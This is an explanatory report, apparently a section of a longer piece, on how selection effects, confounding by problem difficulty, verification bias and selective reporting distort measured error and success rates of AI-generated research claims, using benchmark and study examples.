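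A majority vote adds little if the model makes the same mistake every time. When Sternlicht and colleagues asked models whether individual research ideas were novel, using the majority answer from three replies instead of a single reply raised the accuracy score by an average of only 0.7 points out of 100. The gain was 4.7 points in one of the twelve comparisons, but a single reply did better in five.

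The majority answer can also be consistently wrong. Sternlicht and colleagues gave a computer science professor 25 pairs of ideas that their strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had got wrong after six replies per pair. Each pair contained a highly rated human idea and one that a model had written in a single attempt. The professor found the human idea more novel in every pair. Opus usually favoured the AI idea, so any reply that disagreed would have been right in the professor's opinion. Because the team chose pairs that the judge had got wrong, this result shows that minority answers can be right but not how often they are.

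Asking several models is a weaker safeguard against errors than it seems. Schapiro and colleagues had models from three companies list nouns that were as unrelated as possible, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words for all three model families. These words aren't errors, but they show that models from different companies can converge on the same output when many others were available. Models can also share mistakes, as when two systems built on the same OpenAI model relied on similar unproved lemmas in First Proof's second batch. When models share a mistake, a rare answer may deserve a closer look, though agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right if they don't always share mistakes.

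### Surprising claims and tested results

Surprise depends on a prediction, so it is a sign of error only if whoever makes the prediction does better than chance.

Bansal and colleagues' results for Kaggle competitions give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Claude Fable 5.1's attempts to improve a program failed 12% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted correctly whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases. If Opus were equally accurate for good and bad changes, then for every 100 of Fable's attempts:

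| Opus's prediction | Attempts | Failures | Share that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The change will help | 74 | 2 | 3% |
| The change will hurt | 26 | 10 | 38% |

By this estimate, attempts that Opus expected to fail would fail about 13 times as often as the others. Most of them would still succeed, even with Opus being fairly accurate, because so many of Fable's ideas were good. The 82% also covers changes that models had designed to make the score worse, which may have been easier to recognise, so Opus could be less accurate on real attempts to improve it.

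The reviewers of written research proposals seem to have been much worse predictors. Their effectiveness scores for AI ideas correlated at only 0.17 with the scores after execution. If that is typical, their surprise at a proposal is weak evidence of whether it will work.

Researchers can also measure surprise after a test. Bayesian surprise measures how far new evidence shifts a belief. If a scientist thinks a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, and an experiment raises her estimate to 90%, her Bayesian surprise is large. It would also be large if the experiment had lowered her estimate from 90% to 20%, so high Bayesian surprise doesn't mean the hypothesis is true.

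A search for experiments that greatly shift beliefs will tend to select misleading ones, because an accidental result in favour of an unlikely hypothesis also greatly shifts beliefs. With Ioannidis's figures of 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, a hypothesis that had a 50% chance of being true has a 6% chance of being false after a positive result, but one that had only a 5% chance of being true has a 54% chance of being false. Surprising hypotheses can therefore be wrong more often even after passing the same test as the others.

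### How the correlation can mislead

Novel answers may be wrong more often because hard problems lead to both novelty and error. An easy problem often has a familiar solution that works, while every familiar approach may have failed on a hard one. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to easy problems and 100 to hard ones, and that 10% of the easy answers and 60% of the hard ones are wrong, whether or not they are novel. If 20 of the easy answers and 80 of the hard ones are novel, then 50% of all novel answers are wrong, compared with 20% of familiar ones. In this example, novel and familiar answers to problems of the same difficulty are wrong equally often.

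In automated experiments with Claude and other models on training a small language model, ideas that needed new code did worse on average than changes to existing settings. New code is arguably more novel, but it is also harder to write without mistakes, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of novelty from the effect of difficulty.

Raters may also mistake unfamiliar ideas for impossible ones. A sofa with softer cushions is easier to imagine than a car that climbs walls, because similar sofas exist. Some of the −0.74 in the product study may come from this difficulty, and some from ideas that can't work, such as a phone that generates enough wind to blow a person away. An engineer could separate the two by pricing or building the products.

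An apparent flaw may also have nothing to do with what makes an idea new. One AI proposal in the execution study called for a dataset that doesn't exist, so the researcher who carried it out removed that part of the experiment and tested the proposed method anyway. A reviewer who noticed this could reasonably have scored the proposal low for feasibility, even though the problem was easy to fix.

Filtering can create a negative correlation between novelty and soundness where none existed. Suppose a system generates 200 novel and 200 familiar ideas, and half of each group is wrong. A reviewer who values both novelty and soundness may accept an idea that is weak on one because it is strong on the other.

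| Idea | Generated | Share kept | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel and right | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Novel and wrong | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Familiar and right | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Familiar and wrong | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Among the ideas that the reviewer kept, 36% of the novel ones were wrong (50 of 140), compared with 17% of the familiar ones (10 of 60). Before the review, novel and familiar ideas were equally likely to be wrong. The difference arose because the reviewer often kept wrong ideas that were novel but rarely kept wrong ideas that were familiar.

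Reviewers saw only the AI research proposals that a model or one of the researchers had ranked highly, so those proposals had passed through a filter like this. In the product study, raters saw ideas from every participant and model without a filter for quality, so the trade-off there has another explanation.

A different filter can instead make novelty and quality go together. Sternlicht and colleagues took their clearly novel papers from accepted submissions with some of the highest ratings at a conference, and their less novel human papers from rejected submissions with some of the lowest. These are clear examples for testing whether a model recognises novelty, but because they were chosen this way, they can't show how novelty and quality are related in research generally.

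### Separating novelty from difficulty

A better experiment would collect several answers to each problem and compare the novel and familiar answers within each problem, which keeps difficulty constant. Researchers would search the literature to measure each answer's novelty before testing any of them, then test them all, including those a filter would normally discard. Graders would judge the results without knowing the novelty scores.

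The novel approach might still be harder to carry out than the familiar one. Researchers could record how often the software or people failed to implement each answer correctly, and count those failures separately from correctly implemented ideas that did not work. They could also randomly assign a model to use a standard or an unusual approach to each problem. Liu and colleagues similarly assigned human participants at random to two kinds of instruction, but had raters judge the ideas instead of testing them.

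Such an experiment needs far more than 24 ideas. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3, researchers would need about 85 independent ideas, and for −0.2 about 194. This is feasible in machine learning, where software can now carry out hundreds of ideas. In biology it would mean running a laboratory test on every hypothesis, including the ones experts would have rejected.

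## How does the choice of cases distort the measured rates?

Filtering can create a link between novelty and error where none existed, and it can also distort a simple error rate. A published rate depends on which problems someone chose, which answers a person or program chose to submit, which answers people checked, and what they reported. Each of these choices can make a model look better or worse than it is.

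### Which problems people choose

A list of easy problems makes models look better. Thomas Bloom, writing with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, says that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website popularised them. Their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He names three exceptions, each the subject of many earlier papers, including the unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A success rate that combines forgotten and famous problems is a poor guide to how models do on either kind.

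Lists of open problems also go out of date, so a model can get credit for rediscovering a known answer. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing models, removed one problem from an earlier version of its list because the answer was already in the literature. It took four others off the open list because someone had resolved them in 2026.

Many benchmarks distort rates in the other direction, because their organisers keep only problems that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam did this, so the models used as a filter started with scores near zero. Such a filter also exaggerates later progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the organisers keep the 50 or so that it gets wrong. It scores 0% on the new test by construction, but it would get about half of the questions right if asked them again. A new model of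 the same ability would therefore seem to be an improvement, from 0% to about 50%.

FrontierMath Erdős leaves out the problems that AI had already solved by August 2026, so models score lower on it than they would on the original list. A related benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of problems whose solutions are objects that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Its organisers estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system would score 60–90%. In July 2026 they removed two problems because the checking programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

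### Which answer people see

A model looks better if it makes many attempts and people see only the best one. GPT-6 Astra's official score on FrontierMath Erdős, with one attempt per statement, was 3% (two of 68). Epoch AI made extra attempts with larger budgets and other settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five statements, or 7%. The total cost rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000, so the average cost of a solution rose from about $10,000 to at least $44,000. An announcement that Astra had solved five open problems would have been true, but readers would not have known that the solutions took more than 190 attempts.

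Extra attempts helped on only a few problems. Astra solved the two statements from the official run in all ten of its attempts at them, and three others in four of ten attempts. It completed 172 attempts at another 56 statements and solved none. Attempts at the same problem are therefore far from independent, so we can't predict how much more attempts would help by assuming that each new one has a 3% chance of success.

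If scores depend partly on luck, the highest score tends to overstate how good that candidate is. Suppose 100 programs can each solve exactly half of the problems in some field, and a team tests each program on 100 random problems. Most will score between 45 and 55, but the best will score about 62 or 63 by chance. On a new set of problems, that program will probably score about 50. This effect is called regression to the mean, and the execution study of research ideas largely avoided it.

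If the programs really do differ in ability, only part of the winner's lead will disappear. When both ability and luck roughly follow a bell curve,

expected score on a new test = average + r × (first score − average)

where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. If the average is 50 and r is 0.5, a program that scored 68 should score about 59 next time. The expected loss is greater with more candidates or a noisier test. Bansal and colleagues tested each idea for improving a Kaggle program only once, so the largest gains they measured would probably shrink if they repeated the tests. An exact score can't shrink in this way. FunSearch's cap set will have 512 members whenever anyone counts them.

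A model can lower its claim error rate by skipping problems it would have got wrong, but skipping can't raise its success rate. Skipping also makes systems harder to compare. In First Proof's third batch, Siege answered five problems and MerLean answered all ten, so their error rates cover different sets of problems. If Siege skipped the hardest ones, its error rate is lower partly because its problems were easier. Comparing the two systems only on the five problems both answered would be fairer.

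### Which answers people check

Published error rates often cover only the answers that a verifier passed on to people. Doctors have a similar problem, called verification bias, when they evaluate a diagnostic test, because patients who test positive usually get a definitive examination and most who test negative don't.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a blood test for a disease. Doctors biopsy all 200 who test positive and confirm the disease in 120. They also biopsy a random 80 of the 800 who test negative and confirm it in four. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the test seems to have found 120 of 124 cases, or 97%. But each of those 80 patients represents ten who tested negative, so the test probably missed about 40 cases, not four, and found 120 of about 160, or about 75%.

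Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for this bias in 1983. Its simplest form weights each checked case by the inverse of its chance of being checked. A patient with a positive test had a 100% chance of a biopsy and gets a weight of 1, while a patient with a negative test had a 10% chance and gets a weight of 10.

The correction works only if researchers know what determined each patient's chance of being checked. If the doctors had picked the 80 patients who looked most ill, multiplying by ten would overestimate the number of missed cases. Every group also needs some chance of being checked, since weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody checked.

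In Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems, nobody examined the 488 of 700 attempts that its verifier did not keep. Experts found 63 technically correct answers among the 200 they graded, so at least 9% of all attempts succeeded. If the 488 unexamined attempts and the 12 ambiguous answers were also correct, the success rate would be 80%. That is hardly plausible, but the grading doesn't rule it out.

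A small random sample would narrow the range considerably. Suppose the experts grade 50 of the 488 rejected drafts and find two that are technically correct. Each graded draft represents 488/50, or 9.76, rejected ones.

| Aletheia's verifier | Answers | Graded | Correct | Weight | Estimated correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | 200 | 200 | 63 | 1 | 63 |
| Rejected (invented sample) | 488 | 50 | 2 | 9.76 | 19.5 |

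The estimated success rate is then 82.5 out of 700, or about 12%. The 95% Wilson interval for two out of 50 is roughly 1% to 13%, so between 5 and 66 of the rejected drafts would be right. If we count the 12 ambiguous answers as wrong, the success rate is between 10% and 18%. Grading 50 more answers would have narrowed the range from 9–80% to this one.

In the same invented sample, the verifier would have kept about 76% of the right answers and 23% of the wrong ones. The claim error rate would be about 88% among all candidates before filtering, compared with the published 68.5% among the answers the verifier kept. The missing grades therefore make Aletheia's success rate look worse than it was, because nobody counts the right answers among the rejects, but they make its raw error rate look better. These calculations assume that every rejected attempt left a gradable draft. Attempts that left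 no answer would count as abstentions.

Rejected drafts don't all need the same chance of being sampled. If the verifier nearly accepted 100 of the 488, the experts might grade 40 of those and only ten of the other 388. Each graded draft would then have a weight of 2.5 in the first group and 38.8 in the second. This is efficient if most of the mistaken rejections are near misses. But a single correct draft among the ten would add almost 39 to the estimated number of right answers, so the estimate could vary a lot from one sample to another.

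When cases aren't sampled at random, people tend to check whatever interests or worries them. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that the Erdős problems website already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs say they aren't qualified to check them. If experts volunteer mainly for promising proofs, the error rate among checked proofs will understate the error rate among the rest. An audit that starts with suspicious cases, such as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, has the opposite effect.

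### Which results people report

Tao's main complaint about public evidence on AI and mathematics is that "successes are announced and failures are not". Ten announced solutions could come from 20 attempts or from 20,000. He also says that commercial and other non-scientific incentives affect what people disclose. Adamczewski and Bloom draw four shortcomings from his lecture and add a fifth:

1. Nobody outside a project knows which problems the model tried and failed to solve.
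2. Developers often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost of the computing.
3. Mathematicians may have guided the model, but the prompts are unpublished.
4. Part of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the training data.
5. Nobody has tested different models on the same problems, so an older or rival model might have done equally well.

The first four usually make a model look better. The last can make it look better or worse relative to other models.

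Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the most impressive results have come from AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them. OpenAI's October release is at least a partial exception. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, its 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems and fall into 372 families of related results. The success rate would be 18% if every manuscript solved a different problem, or 9% if each family counted as one solved problem. But about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, so both rates are for claimed successes. The number of attempted problems also doesn't show how hard the failed ones were or how many attempts each received.

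Volunteers keep a wiki of AI work on Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research*, by Jiang and colleagues, describes it as an observational register, meaning that it collects what people reported rather than the results of a planned experiment. Dividing its successes by its total entries would not give a success rate, because people who fail to solve a problem with a chatbot have little reason to add an entry.

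A survey of papers has the same limitation, even if it covers every paper. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) searched all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had contributed to the mathematics. These papers yielded 717 records of named open problems, of which 510 (71%) were labelled "fully resolved".

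The 71% is not a success rate, because mathematicians rarely write a paper about a problem they failed to solve. It doesn't measure correctness either, because a language model assigned the labels from the authors' descriptions and nobody checked the proofs. Some labels look wrong. For example, the oldest "resolved" problem on a list in the survey is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, so the paper may have put a known proof into computer-readable form. Jin and colleagues describe their results as evidence of what people are claiming and warn against treating them as a count of solved problems. They are still checking the labels by hand.

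Research on fluid equations gives an idea of how large the combined distortion can be. These equations predict how liquids and gases move, and many teams have tried to solve them faster with neural networks. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 papers that compared such a method with a standard one. In 76 of them (93%), the authors claimed that the new method was better, but 60 of those 76 claims (79%) relied on a comparison with a weak baseline.

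One common mistake was to compare a fast but rough neural network with a slow but very precise standard program. The standard program can also run much faster at lower accuracy, so a fair test compares the two at equal accuracy or equal speed. Another mistake was to choose an inefficient standard method. When McGreivy and Hakim used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten papers, the standard method did better in seven. In one case, a claimed thousandfold speed-up fell to sevenfold. In another, a method reported to be a thousand times faster was actually ten times slower.

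These ten papers were not a random sample, so their 70% error rate can't be applied to the other weak comparisons. Three of the ten claims were true despite their weak baselines. But papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements, which suggests that readers should be most careful with the most impressive results.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for selective reporting. They examined 60 papers about a popular kind of neural network that specialists know is slower than standard methods for these equations. Only 8% gave its speed relative to a standard method in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that authors leave out unfavourable comparisons. The review covers specialised networks rather than language models, and only papers available by April 2023, so its percentages can't be applied directly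 to claims made by chatbots.

Selective reporting was common long before AI. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues of publicly funded social science experiments. Researchers had never written up roughly two thirds of the null results, those in which the expected effect did not appear. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites the same study's finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published.

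Lee and Chauhan both worry that models trained on a literature that leaves out failures will overestimate how often experiments succeed. If they do, the missing failures distort the models' claims as well as the published rates. This is plausible but largely untested. Lee proposes asking models to predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials, but has not done so. Chauhan calculates that an automated research system could more than double the distortion, but gets that figure by multiplying three rough assumptions.

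### Designs that prevent selection effects

Researchers can prevent most of these effects if they settle the rules before a model starts work. Each precaution has its own gap.

| Selection effect | Precaution | What it still misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People choose problems that suit a model | Fix the problem list in advance | The whole list may be unusually easy or hard |
| People see the best of many attempts | Fix and disclose the budget | What a larger budget would achieve |
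| The top-scored candidate was lucky | Test it again on new data | Flaws that both tests share |
| Nobody grades the rejected answers | Grade a random sample of them | Successes too rare to appear in the sample |
| Failures go unreported | Publish every result | Private trials before the official test |
| Graders favour people or a particular model | Hide who wrote each answer | A writing style that gives the author away |

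FrontierMath Erdős has a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and published results for every problem. During the official run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The disproof cost $405, which was over budget, because Epoch AI had not known the unreleased model's real price. Epoch AI therefore left it out of the official score. Without a limit set in advance, it would have been tempting to count the disproof.

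First Proof's second batch was graded blind, and its organisers ran the systems themselves, so entrants could not submit only their best results. But blinding may not work well if graders recognise a model's style, as many reviewers in *IdeaTaste* apparently did.

In experimental science, registered reports serve a similar purpose. A journal reviews the plan before the experiment and promises to publish the result whatever it is. Lee cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Some of this difference may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports for machine learning too. They also want funders to pay specialists to set challenge problems whose answers can be checked reliably, which would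 leave researchers less freedom to choose a weak baseline.

Even a perfectly run test of this kind measures the rate for only one list of problems. Bloom calls his selection for FrontierMath Erdős "very personal and subjective". Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, collections of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so one new insight could conceivably solve several at once. Requiring a Lean proof can also make a model look worse at mathematics than it is, because the model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it.

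A fixed list of problems becomes less useful over time because later models may learn published solutions in training. Epoch AI suggests removing problems that people or AI systems solved before a model's training data ends, and comparing all models on the rest. This avoids giving credit for memorised answers, but it leaves only the problems that no one had managed to solve by then, so the list gets harder as it shrinks. A new model's score on the remaining problems therefore can't be compared with an older model's score on the full list.

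Fixed lists also leave out claims that nobody asked for. A model may mention an unexpected side effect while summarising a patient's notes, or suggest a new conjecture while helping with a proof. To measure how often such claims are wrong, researchers would need to randomly sample ordinary sessions, extract every surprising or novel claim, and have experts grade each one, including those that users ignored. Privacy concerns would limit access to the sessions, and many of the claims could be tested only by experiment. Researchers would also have to count the sessions without such claims to estimate how often users should expect one.
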